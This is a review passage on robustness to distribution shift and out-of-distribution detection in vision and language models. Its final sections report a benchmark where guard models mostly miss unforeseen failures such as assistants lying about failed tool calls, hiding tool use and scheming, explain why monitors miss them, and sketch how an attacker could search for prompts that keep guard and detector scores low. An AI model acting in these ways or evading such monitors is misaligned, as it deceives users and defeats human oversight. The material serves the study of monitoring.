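The critics' case began with networks that are small by today's standards. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained a separate ResNet-50 on each of several distortions, using photographs from 16 everyday categories such as dogs and cars. They compared the networks with people who saw each image for a fifth of a second. Each network beat the people on the distortion it had trained on, but this training improved performance only slightly on a few other distortions and reduced it on some. To people, salt-and-pepper noise (which turns random pixels black or white) looks much like uniform noise (which changes every pixel by a random amount), but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did little better than guessing on uniform noise.

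Networks trained on more distortions still did poorly on one they had not seen. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on eight distortions each, leaving out one of the two kinds of noise. Both networks did well on all eight but reached only 11–14% accuracy on the missing noise. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

This was a severe test, because the images with uniform noise were also grey and had only 30% of their normal contrast. Rusak and colleagues later found that Gaussian noise of a well-chosen strength did improve accuracy on corruptions other than noise. The 2018 result is therefore evidence that transfer can fail almost completely, but not that it always does. The human results also suggest that broad transfer is possible, because people recognised objects under many distortions they had almost certainly never seen before.

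In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) studied when transfer occurs. AugMix had excluded operations that overlap with the test corruptions, but they found that augmented images can still resemble those corruptions. For example, averaging several shifted copies of an image makes it look blurred. Networks trained on such images did much better on motion blur, even though their training included no blur operation, while networks trained on colour changes did not.

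To measure this resemblance, they described each transformation t by its average effect on a network's internal representation z:

f(t) = average over images x of [z(t(x)) − z(x)].

The distance between a training method and a corruption is then

min over sampled augmentations a of ‖f(a) − average f of the corruption‖.

The formula uses the closest augmentation instead of the average one because a few similar examples are enough. Networks trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (random bright and dark pixels) had low error on impulse noise until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

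The team then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with all 512 combinations of nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 standard corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so combinations closer to a corruption tended to give lower error on it.

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that resemble nothing in training. Mintun and colleagues designed 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, adjusting their strength so that an ordinary ResNet-50 made about as many errors as before. They fixed this procedure before looking at how the different training methods performed. The table gives the reduction in error compared with ordinary training, in percentage points:

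| Training method | ImageNet-C | New corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment (automatically chosen operations) | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Gaussian noise in square patches | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Learned noise | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| AugMix with DeepAugment | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Two training augmentations, AugMix and adding patches of noise, performed equally well on ImageNet-C. On new corruptions, AugMix kept about 60% of its gain, while the noise patches kept only about an eighth of theirs. Varied augmentation seems to transfer better, perhaps because it is more likely to include a distortion similar to any given change.

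Even the 60% is an overestimate, because much of it came from two of the ten new corruptions, one of which resembles impulse noise. Without those two, AugMix gained 3.1 points and the noise patches gained 0.2. Five networks that relied less on augmentation showed no consistent loss on the new corruptions, so these were not simply harder.

These two studies are now mainly of historical interest because they tested networks trained on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. With models trained on web data, it is much harder to know which changes were absent from training.

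### Near-copies and whole styles in web data

CLIP recognises sketches far better than ImageNet classifiers with similar accuracy on photographs. But the web images it learned from include many sketches, and some may be copies of the test images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) studied an open version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, a collection of web images. They found that the collection contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the sketches in ImageNet-Sketch, a standard test set. The model was 35% accurate on sketches with no close match in the collection and up to 69% accurate on those with a duplicate.

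This difference doesn't show what caused CLIP's success, because conventional sketches may be both easier to recognise and more common on the web. The team therefore retrained CLIP without the similar images. For each test sketch, it found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every web image that was more similar to the sketch than that one. This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images, and the remaining images were no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet's are.

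Near-copies evidently explain little of CLIP's success. Accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet classifier with the same accuracy on photographs would be expected to score about 14%, so CLIP kept roughly 85% of its advantage over such a classifier. The same procedure for ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic and other renditions, lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

But deleting the sketches closest to the test images leaves millions of others. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, estimated that at least 6.4% of the images left after a similar pruning for six test sets were still renditions, such as drawings and paintings. They therefore tried to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, counting an image as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, and used most of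 these labels to train classifiers that could sort the rest. This gave 57 million images that were almost all photographs. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets. The resulting accuracies were:

| Training data for CLIP (57 million images) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
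| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing less than a quarter of the photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and barely affected accuracy on photographs. Adding more photographs did not make up for the lack of renditions. Across training sets of 4 to 57 million images, CLIP trained only on photographs kept about 40% of the usual accuracy on most rendition tests. This may overstate how well it generalises, because the classifier used to select photographs had a precision of 98%, so about a million images in the largest training set would not clearly be photographs.

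The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible if CLIP can combine a familiar style with a familiar object, although the 2024 paper presents its result as a direct challenge to the 2023 one. A model that has learned from photographs of dogs and sketches of cats may recognise a sketch of a dog. Removing only the dog sketches from training would then do little harm, while removing all sketches would do a lot. The 2023 paper raises this possibility but does not test it. Recognising new combinations is a form of generalisation, but it requires both the style and the object to be in the training data.

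CLIP also kept some of its advantage when renditions were removed from its training data. On new or unusual photographs, such as objects seen from odd angles, the models trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness as CLIP trained on ordinary web data. But nobody had removed unusual photographs from the training data, so this part of the advantage could also come from having seen similar images. Photographs did help somewhat with renditions, since models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy.

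### LAION-C

Researchers can invent a change that is unlikely to be in the training data instead of removing one from it. To build LAION-C, Li and colleagues applied six artificial distortions at five strengths to photographs from 16 broad categories, producing more than 130,000 test images.

To check that these images were less familiar than those of ImageNet-C, the team compared the features that a CLIP network extracted from each collection with its features for LAION images. The measure was the Fréchet inception distance,

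‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁S₂)^½),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two collections, S₁ and S₂ describe how the features spread out, and tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This supports the claim that LAION-C is less familiar, but an average distance can't rule out that a few similar images exist, and Mintun and colleagues had found that a few can be enough.

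Most models are less accurate on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence that the distortions are unfamiliar, because some of them also destroy information. For example, the overlaid patches cover about 66% of the object at the mildest strength and 92% at the strongest.

Besides the 58 vision models, the team tested 19 people, who completed 11,400 trials in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to choose a category, and they received bonus payments for high accuracy. The table compares the best person on each distortion with EVA, the vision model with the highest overall score, and with ViT-H, a large model trained on two billion web images. The last column gives ViT-H's accuracy after training on the distortions themselves.

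| Distortion | Best person | EVA | ViT-H | ViT-H after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of other pictures | 58.0% | 48.8% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Bent vertical lines | 55.3% | 53.6% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Displaced strips and colours | 78.7% | 70.8% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 63.4% | 97.2% | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Overlaid shapes | 40.4% | 81.0% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Overlaid patches of other photographs | 35.7% | 53.4% | 24.6% | 67.4% |
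| Average | 55.2% | 67.5% | 57.3% | 87.7% |

The best models matched or beat the best human observers overall. The average person scored 47.0%, and a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. In 2018, people were more robust than networks on nearly every distortion the networks had not been trained on. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models have become better at handling unexpected inputs, not just distortions they were trained on.

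Supporters can also cite how models ranked on the two benchmarks. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, so about 83% of pairs of models came in the same order on both, ignoring ties. Models that did better on ImageNet-C therefore tended to do better on very different distortions too. But the gains on ImageNet-C need not have caused the other gains, since models that are more accurate on familiar images also tend to do better on unfamiliar ones.

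EVA's lead over people came entirely from the checkerboard, the shapes and the patches. Li and colleagues suspect that models use whatever background remains visible when shapes or patches hide most of the object. A model could identify a boat from the water around it, which is the same kind of shortcut as identifying a cow from grass. EVA had also learned by predicting hidden parts of images, so partly covered objects were not entirely new to it. But such training doesn't guarantee success. BEiT v2, which also learned from partly hidden images, scored 43.8% with overlaid patches but only 11.8% with overlaid shapes.

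### What training on the distortions did

The last column of the table comes from an experiment on whether LAION-C can be solved at all. Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions. Average accuracy rose by about 30 points, and accuracy on images with the strongest vertical lines rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. Accuracy on undistorted images hardly changed (99.8% before and 99.2% after).

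Most of the images that ViT-H originally got wrong therefore still contained enough clues, but the model had not learned to use them. This supports the critics, because training on two billion web images had left a gap that could mostly be closed with a modest amount of directly relevant data. The team does not recommend training on such data as a route to robustness. It suspects the fine-tuned model uses clues that people would not, and it asks developers to keep LAION-C out of training data so that the benchmark remains useful.

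Newer results suggest that gains from test-time adaptation also depend on the distortion. In *Back to Source*, Yang, Chen and Huang (2026) compared ten adaptation methods, including their own, on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Before adaptation, the model scored 49.8% on the strongest ImageNet-C corruptions and 16.2% on LAION-C at medium strength. (These scores are not comparable with those in the table, which come from an easier task with 16 categories.) All ten methods improved accuracy on ImageNet-C, but on LAION-C five improved it, two left it unchanged and three lowered it. Tent raised accuracy to 58.1% on ImageNet-C but lowered it to 0.8% on LAION-C.

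Tent makes a network more confident in its current predictions, and on LAION-C most of those predictions were already wrong. Tent may therefore have failed as much because the distortions were hard as because they were new. Yang and colleagues' own method achieved the best result there, 26.3%. It adjusts a few extra inputs to the network until the features of the new images have a similar average and spread to those of the training images.

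*Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* (2026) reports a much higher starting accuracy on LAION-C, 51.4%, and a gain of 6.1 points from its adaptation method. Its network had almost the same accuracy on sketches as the one in *Back to Source* (45.8% against 46.6%), so the difference on LAION-C is probably due to milder distortions. LAION-C scores are hard to interpret without knowing the distortion strength and the number of categories.

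ImageNet-C is also still used to test models trained on web data. In *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP scored about 24.5% on ImageNet-C without adaptation and 36.1% with it. These scores are a problem for the simplest version of the critics' argument, because a kind of change can evidently be present in the training data and still be too rare or too mild to prepare a model for severe cases.

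### How to separate the two explanations

The evidence suggests that gains extend to nearby changes and to new combinations of familiar parts, then shrink as the change becomes less like anything in training. Resemblance to the training data explains much of the improvement, as the critics argue, and the experiments with removed renditions show this most clearly. It does not explain all of it, because AugMix also produced gains on corruptions chosen to be unlike ImageNet-C, and CLIP kept much of its advantage after the near-copies were removed.

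Part of the disagreement is about which changes count as new. Someone could say that a network trained on overlaid, shifted copies of images has generalised to motion blur, or that it has in effect already trained on blur. Both descriptions imply better results on blur, but they lead to different expectations for changes less like those in training.

A better test would use training data that researchers can search, so that they can confirm a change is absent. They would finish training several models, including one with ordinary training, before a separate team picked test changes at various distances from the training data. If the gains are general, they should stay about the same as the distance grows, while gains that come from familiarity should fall towards zero.

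The test also has to separate unfamiliar changes from impossible ones. As in the LAION-C experiment, the researchers could train another copy of the ordinary model on each new change to see how much accuracy is achievable. The share of the possible gain that a method achieves is

(accuracy with the method − ordinary accuracy) / (accuracy after training on the change − ordinary accuracy).

If ordinary training scores 40% on a distortion, the method 50% and training directly on that distortion 80%, the method has achieved a quarter of the possible gain. A low score on a distortion that hides the whole object would not count against the method, because training directly on it would not help either.

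No study described here meets all these conditions. Mintun and colleagues came close but did not measure the accuracy achievable on each new corruption. The experiments on renditions controlled the training data but tested only one, well-known change of style. LAION-C's developers measured what direct training could achieve but could only estimate how unfamiliar the distortions were to models trained on billions of images.

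A test of unseen changes is useful only for a limited time, because developers can tune later methods to it once it is public. Mintun and colleagues therefore recommend treating corruptions like ordinary data, with separate sets for training, for choosing settings and for the final test. Fifteen corruptions are very few to divide this way. Outsiders can still choose new tests for most large language models after training, as Han and colleagues did with their trained attackers. But without access to the training data, they can't establish that a model which passed had resisted something absent from its training.

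## Whether a network can recognise an unfamiliar input

Even if nobody can be sure that a network will cope with changes absent from its training, a developer can have it defer to a person. But deferring only helps if the network can detect the inputs it is likely to get wrong, including kinds that nobody foresaw. Supporters of detection argue that detecting an unfamiliar input is easier than classifying it, since a system can flag a toaster as unlike every animal in its training data without being able to identify it. Critics reply that developers also have to build the detector from familiar data, without examples of what it is supposed to find, so it may fail on new inputs for the same reasons as the classifier.

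### Detection scores

The usual baseline is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability that the network gives to its top answer. Softmax depends only on the differences between the class scores, so this measure ignores how high the scores are overall. The energy score keeps that information:

E(x) = −T · log Σ_c exp(f_c(x) / T),

where f_c is the score for class c and T is a temperature, often set to 1. The higher the energy, the more likely the input is to be unfamiliar, as *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) explains.

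Suppose a classifier gives cow and camel scores of 12 and 5 for one photograph, and 8 and 1 for another. The difference is 7 both times, so the probability of "cow" is 99.9% for both. The energies are −12 and −8, which marks the second photograph as less familiar. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives a real example: a familiar image and a house number had softmax probabilities of 1.00 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Energy can also fail, because the top class's score in a ReLU network may keep rising as an input moves away from the training data. The energy then falls without limit, and the input looks increasingly familiar.

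Distance scores, such as the Mahalanobis distance or the distance to the k nearest training examples (KNN), use the network's internal representations instead. GRAM, another detector, compares activation statistics from early, middle and late layers with those for familiar inputs.

### Why likelihood can mislead

One possible way to recognise unfamiliar images is to model the inputs directly. A generative model learns a probability density p(x) over images, and a classifier could refuse any image with a low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* with Glow, a model that computes its density exactly. They measured bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

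After training on CIFAR-10, the generative model Glow averaged 3.46 bits per value on new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.39 on images of house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher probability density. Each image has 3,072 values, so Glow gave a typical house number a density about 2^3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. Two other types of generative model also gave the house numbers higher densities, and a Glow model trained on pictures of clothing gave higher densities to handwritten digits than to clothing.

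Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect largely to the average and variance of the pixel values. As a simplified example, suppose a model has learned that each value follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The log-density of a value v is then a constant minus v²/8. For familiar images, v² averages 4, which lowers the log-density by 0.5 per value. For plainer images with the same average and a standard deviation of 1, v² averages 1, which lowers it by only 0.125. Over 3,072 values, the log-density of the plainer images is higher by more than 1,000 on average, even though the model never trained on them. A model trained on the plainer images would instead give the more varied ones a low density, which fits the finding that Glow trained on house numbers did not give higher densities to CIFAR-10.

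### What familiar data can teach a detector

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when any method could succeed at detecting unfamiliar inputs. They call detection learnable for a set of possible unfamiliar sources if some method, given enough familiar training examples, can get its error as close as desired to the lowest possible error for every source in the set. They prove that no method can do this if the set is unrestricted, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap.

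In the extreme case, unfamiliar inputs look exactly like familiar ones. If 30% of the inputs a network receives in use are unfamiliar, accepting everything is best and gives an error rate of 30%. If 70% are unfamiliar, rejecting everything is best. The training data are the same in both cases, so no method can choose correctly in both.

Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, detection is unlearnable if infinitely many inputs are possible and the detector has limited complexity, as a network of fixed size normally does. If the number of possible inputs is finite, detection can be learnable, but the detector must be able to represent nearly every way of dividing them into familiar and unfamiliar. Digital images are finite in number, but this helps little in practice because there are 256^3,072 possible images of CIFAR-10's size, a number with about 7,400 digits.

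Fang and colleagues also show that detection is learnable in some settings. If only a finite number of familiar distributions are possible, detection is learnable if and only if, for each distribution, a single detector can do nearly as well as possible on both the familiar inputs and every unfamiliar source that might accompany them. They conclude that detection can succeed when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style, but that we should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

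Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, give a more optimistic result for the case where every unfamiliar input lies more than a distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept whatever lies within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. The number of examples needed depends on the familiar distribution, and no fixed number is enough for every distribution unless the familiar inputs lie in a region of known size. They also prove that detection is not learnable in general if the two kinds of input are separate but can be arbitrarily close, even when the method can use any number of examples.

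Their detector requires the developer to know τ, and it may need an impractical amount of data. If familiar inputs vary in 20 independent ways and the training examples must cover ten steps of each, there are 10^20 combinations. The theory therefore gives some support to detecting inputs far from the training data, but much less to detecting those nearby.

### Calibration as the shift grows

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran one of the first large comparisons of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. They applied 16 kinds of image damage at five strengths to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the damage increased, whatever the method. The table gives the calibration error for the median of the 80 conditions and for the upper quartile, which a quarter of the conditions exceeded:

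| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Test-time dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling divides the class scores by a number fitted on undamaged images. It worked well for mild damage, but its error on CIFAR-10 more than tripled between the median and the upper quartile. Ensembles held up best under heavy damage, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not give the same benefit, so the ensembles' advantage did not come simply from their size.

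An ensemble was less well calibrated than dropout or an ordinary network when predicting advertising clicks from scrambled inputs. The median calibration error was 0.085 for dropout, 0.097 for the ordinary network and 0.100 for the ensemble. Temperature scaling, at 0.113, was worse than leaving the ordinary network unadjusted. In a test with DNA sequences, networks trained on ten classes of bacteria were given sequences from those classes and 60 others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right.

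### Detectors depend on how the network was trained

These networks are old, and later studies have compared many more detectors. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. Across all the networks, AUROC had almost no correlation with classification accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.04), although researchers had often assumed that a more accurate classifier makes detection easier. AUROC tended to rise with accuracy up to the ordinary network's 76.2% (a correlation of 0.38), but not above that level (−0.08). Most of the less accurate networks had undergone adversarial training, so this rise may partly reflect that method.

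Krumpl and colleagues found that some techniques that raise accuracy, such as Mixup, compress the internal representations and narrow the range of the top scores, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. A developer who adopts such a technique for robustness may therefore weaken the detector. The match between training method and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did separately. SCALE, a detector that reshapes the network's activations before scoring them, had the best average rank, but it performed at or near its best on the ordinary network and its results varied widely on the others.

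The detectors also differed in what they detected. The AUROC scores for three of them, in per cent, were:

| Images to tell apart | Maximum softmax | KNN | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, classified correctly, from unfamiliar | 90.7 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| Familiar, misclassified, from unfamiliar | 67.7 | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Familiar, classified correctly, from familiar, misclassified | 84.8 | 63.2 | 50.0 |

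Maximum softmax probability largely detects likely mistakes. GRAM detects unfamiliar images equally well whether or not the network classifies the familiar ones correctly, but it is no better than chance at spotting mistakes on familiar images. A system that defers to a person should catch both unfamiliar images and mistakes on familiar ones, so it may need more than one score.

Krumpl and colleagues tuned the detectors' settings on data that included some unfamiliar images, so their results may be slightly better than a developer could expect when inputs change in a way nobody foresaw.

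*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) also varied the architecture and training data. It compared 22 scores and used CLIP's representations to sort the unfamiliar test sets into near, middle and far groups. For convolutional networks, scores based on the class outputs, such as energy, did best on near sets. Scores based on distances and angles between representations were more competitive on more distant sets. For fine-tuned vision transformers, the best scores often measured how much of a representation lay outside the main directions of variation in the training data.

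They also tried to predict which scores would suit a new network, using eight measurements of its representations and no unfamiliar data. For each network, the method gave a shortlist of about eight scores. They measured regret, which is how much worse the best score on the list did than the best of all 22. On far test sets, the regret was 0.50, compared with 2.57 for using the best single score for every network and 1.43 for random lists of the same length. Much of the apparent gain therefore comes from having eight choices, and the developer still has to pick one. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, the method did about as well as a random list.

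### Near and far inputs

High scores on standard tests partly reflect easy test sets. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues note that a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 separates CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers with an AUROC above 99.5%. They trained an image generator to make harder cases, which look similar to the training images but cause an ensemble of classifiers to disagree. Many of the images generated for ImageNet contain patches of a real category, arranged in an order that makes the object unrecognisable.

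For one large vision transformer, the AUROC scores, in per cent, were:

| Unfamiliar images | Maximum softmax | Energy | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 95.8 | 96.8 | 99.2 |
| OpenImage-O (other objects) | 93.3 | 95.1 | 98.6 |
| Generated near images | 82.6 | 85.3 | 88.6 |
| Species (animals and plants) | 64.1 | 70.4 | 77.3 |

The ensemble did best on every set, but the choice of test set mattered more than the choice of method. The real photographs of species were harder than the generated images. ImageNet contains many animals, so a new species may differ from a familiar one only in small details.

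### Monitoring language models

The problem is harder for language models, because developers want to catch kinds of bad behaviour they haven't thought of. Many use a guard model, a classifier that labels conversations as safe or unsafe. Guard models are hard to test on unforeseen failures, because existing ones were trained on large safety datasets that may cover any failure a tester can think of.

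Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* by training their own guard models on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations. In their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), the training set resembles ordinary safety data but leaves out several known kinds of failure, which appear in seven test sets. The base models' web data probably still contain these failures, but don't label them as unsafe.

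The team then added two detectors to the guard model. One was the perplexity of the conversation under a model fine-tuned on the safe training conversations. The other was the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's activations from those for safe conversations. The combined score is

guard score + λ · detector score,

with λ as large as possible without lowering the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught. This rule needs no examples of the unforeseen failures. The table gives the share of unsafe conversations that each monitor flagged when its threshold let it flag 1% of familiar safe ones. The last column uses a model's own estimate of how uncertain it was that the conversation was acceptable.

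| Unsafe conversations | Guard model | Guard model and both detectors | Model's stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.1% | 32.4% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% | 21.2% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% | 7.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% | 2.9% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% | 11.1% |
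| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% | 4.6% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar kinds | 31.3% | 39.2% | 7.1% |

Feng and colleagues report higher averages, 38.8% before adding the detectors and 45.7% after, because they include the familiar kinds of failure. With or without those kinds, the detectors added seven or eight points, but the monitor still missed most unforeseen failures, including almost all of those involving tools or code. Ensembles, which work well on images, did not help here. Five guard models together caught slightly fewer failures than one because their outputs were highly correlated.

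The tool failures show how a guard model can go wrong. In the training data, every tool call succeeded and every conversation with tool calls was safe. When a call failed in the test and the assistant claimed it had succeeded, the guard model treated the conversation as another safe use of tools. Perplexity did not reveal the lie because it averages over the whole conversation. If 20 tokens out of 1,000 have a surprise of 8 and the rest have the normal 2, the average rises only to 2.12.

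Unfamiliar conversations are often harmless, so detecting them also causes false alarms. When the team translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model flagged none of them, but adding the Mahalanobis detector raised the false-alarm rate to 98.4%. With 20 Swahili examples in the detector's training data, the rate fell to 7.6% and the monitor caught as many unsafe conversations as before. This fix takes little data, but someone has to notice each new kind of conversation and confirm that it is harmless.

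There is some evidence that larger models and broader training data help. Monitors improved with size from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the smallest model, in its best combination with a detector, did at least as well as a guard model 20 times larger without one. The team also trained guard models on six of the seven kinds of failure and tested them on the seventh. To check whether any gain came from the variety of the training data or only from the seventh kind's similarity to one of the others, the team compared each of these models with a set of six guard models, each trained on one of the six kinds. Training on all six together helped considerably when the seventh kind was scheming or hidden tool use, but made little difference for most of the others.

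### Confidence in language models' answers

Calibration can improve a language model's confidence on familiar questions. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, take the average score z of the tokens in an answer and compute

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a · z + b))),

fitting a and b on questions with known answers. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU, this cut the calibration error on other questions from 0.183 to 0.090.

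Those other questions came from the same exam, so the result is not evidence about unfamiliar ones. Because a and b stay fixed after fitting, the formula cannot adjust if answers with 80% confidence are right only 60% of the time on a new kind of question. Temperature scaling on images has the same weakness, which is a reason to expect the benefit to shrink under a distribution shift. The low figures for stated uncertainty in MOOD also suggest this, although they measure detection of unsafe conversations, not calibration of answers.

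### Inputs found by search

All these tests use inputs that somebody collected or generated without trying to defeat the detector. Suppose one input in a million gets a wrong answer, high confidence and a score that marks it as familiar. A test with 10,000 random inputs has a 1% chance of including such a case, but someone can search for one directly, guided by the answer and the uncertainty score.

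Mukhoti and colleagues ran a search of this kind. They trained a network to alter photographs by minimising

realism loss − λ₁ · visual change + λ₂ · disagreement within an ensemble.

The second term rewards large changes. The third keeps the ensemble in agreement. This is meant to preserve the subject of the photograph, but it also favours changes that leave classifiers confident. On the altered ImageNet photographs, four vision transformers had calibration errors of 23–29%, compared with 2–4% on the originals and 13–19% on the worst type of damage in ImageNet-C. The transformers were consistently overconfident. None of the four belonged to the ensemble used in the search, so the failures carried over to networks the search had not targeted.

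The team used CIFAR-10 to check that altered images keep their subject. If the changes made some ImageNet objects unrecognisable, part of the error would come from labels that no longer fit, but even then the networks should have been less confident.

An attacker can use the same approach against a language model by searching for a prompt that obtains harmful content while keeping both the guard score and the detector score low. A second score makes the search harder, but an attacker who can see its values can also use them to guide the search. MOOD's conversations did not come from such a search, so its figures probably overstate how many failures the monitors would catch under attack. A stricter test would train an attacker against the guard model and the detectors together, as Han and colleagues did against models defended by consistency training.
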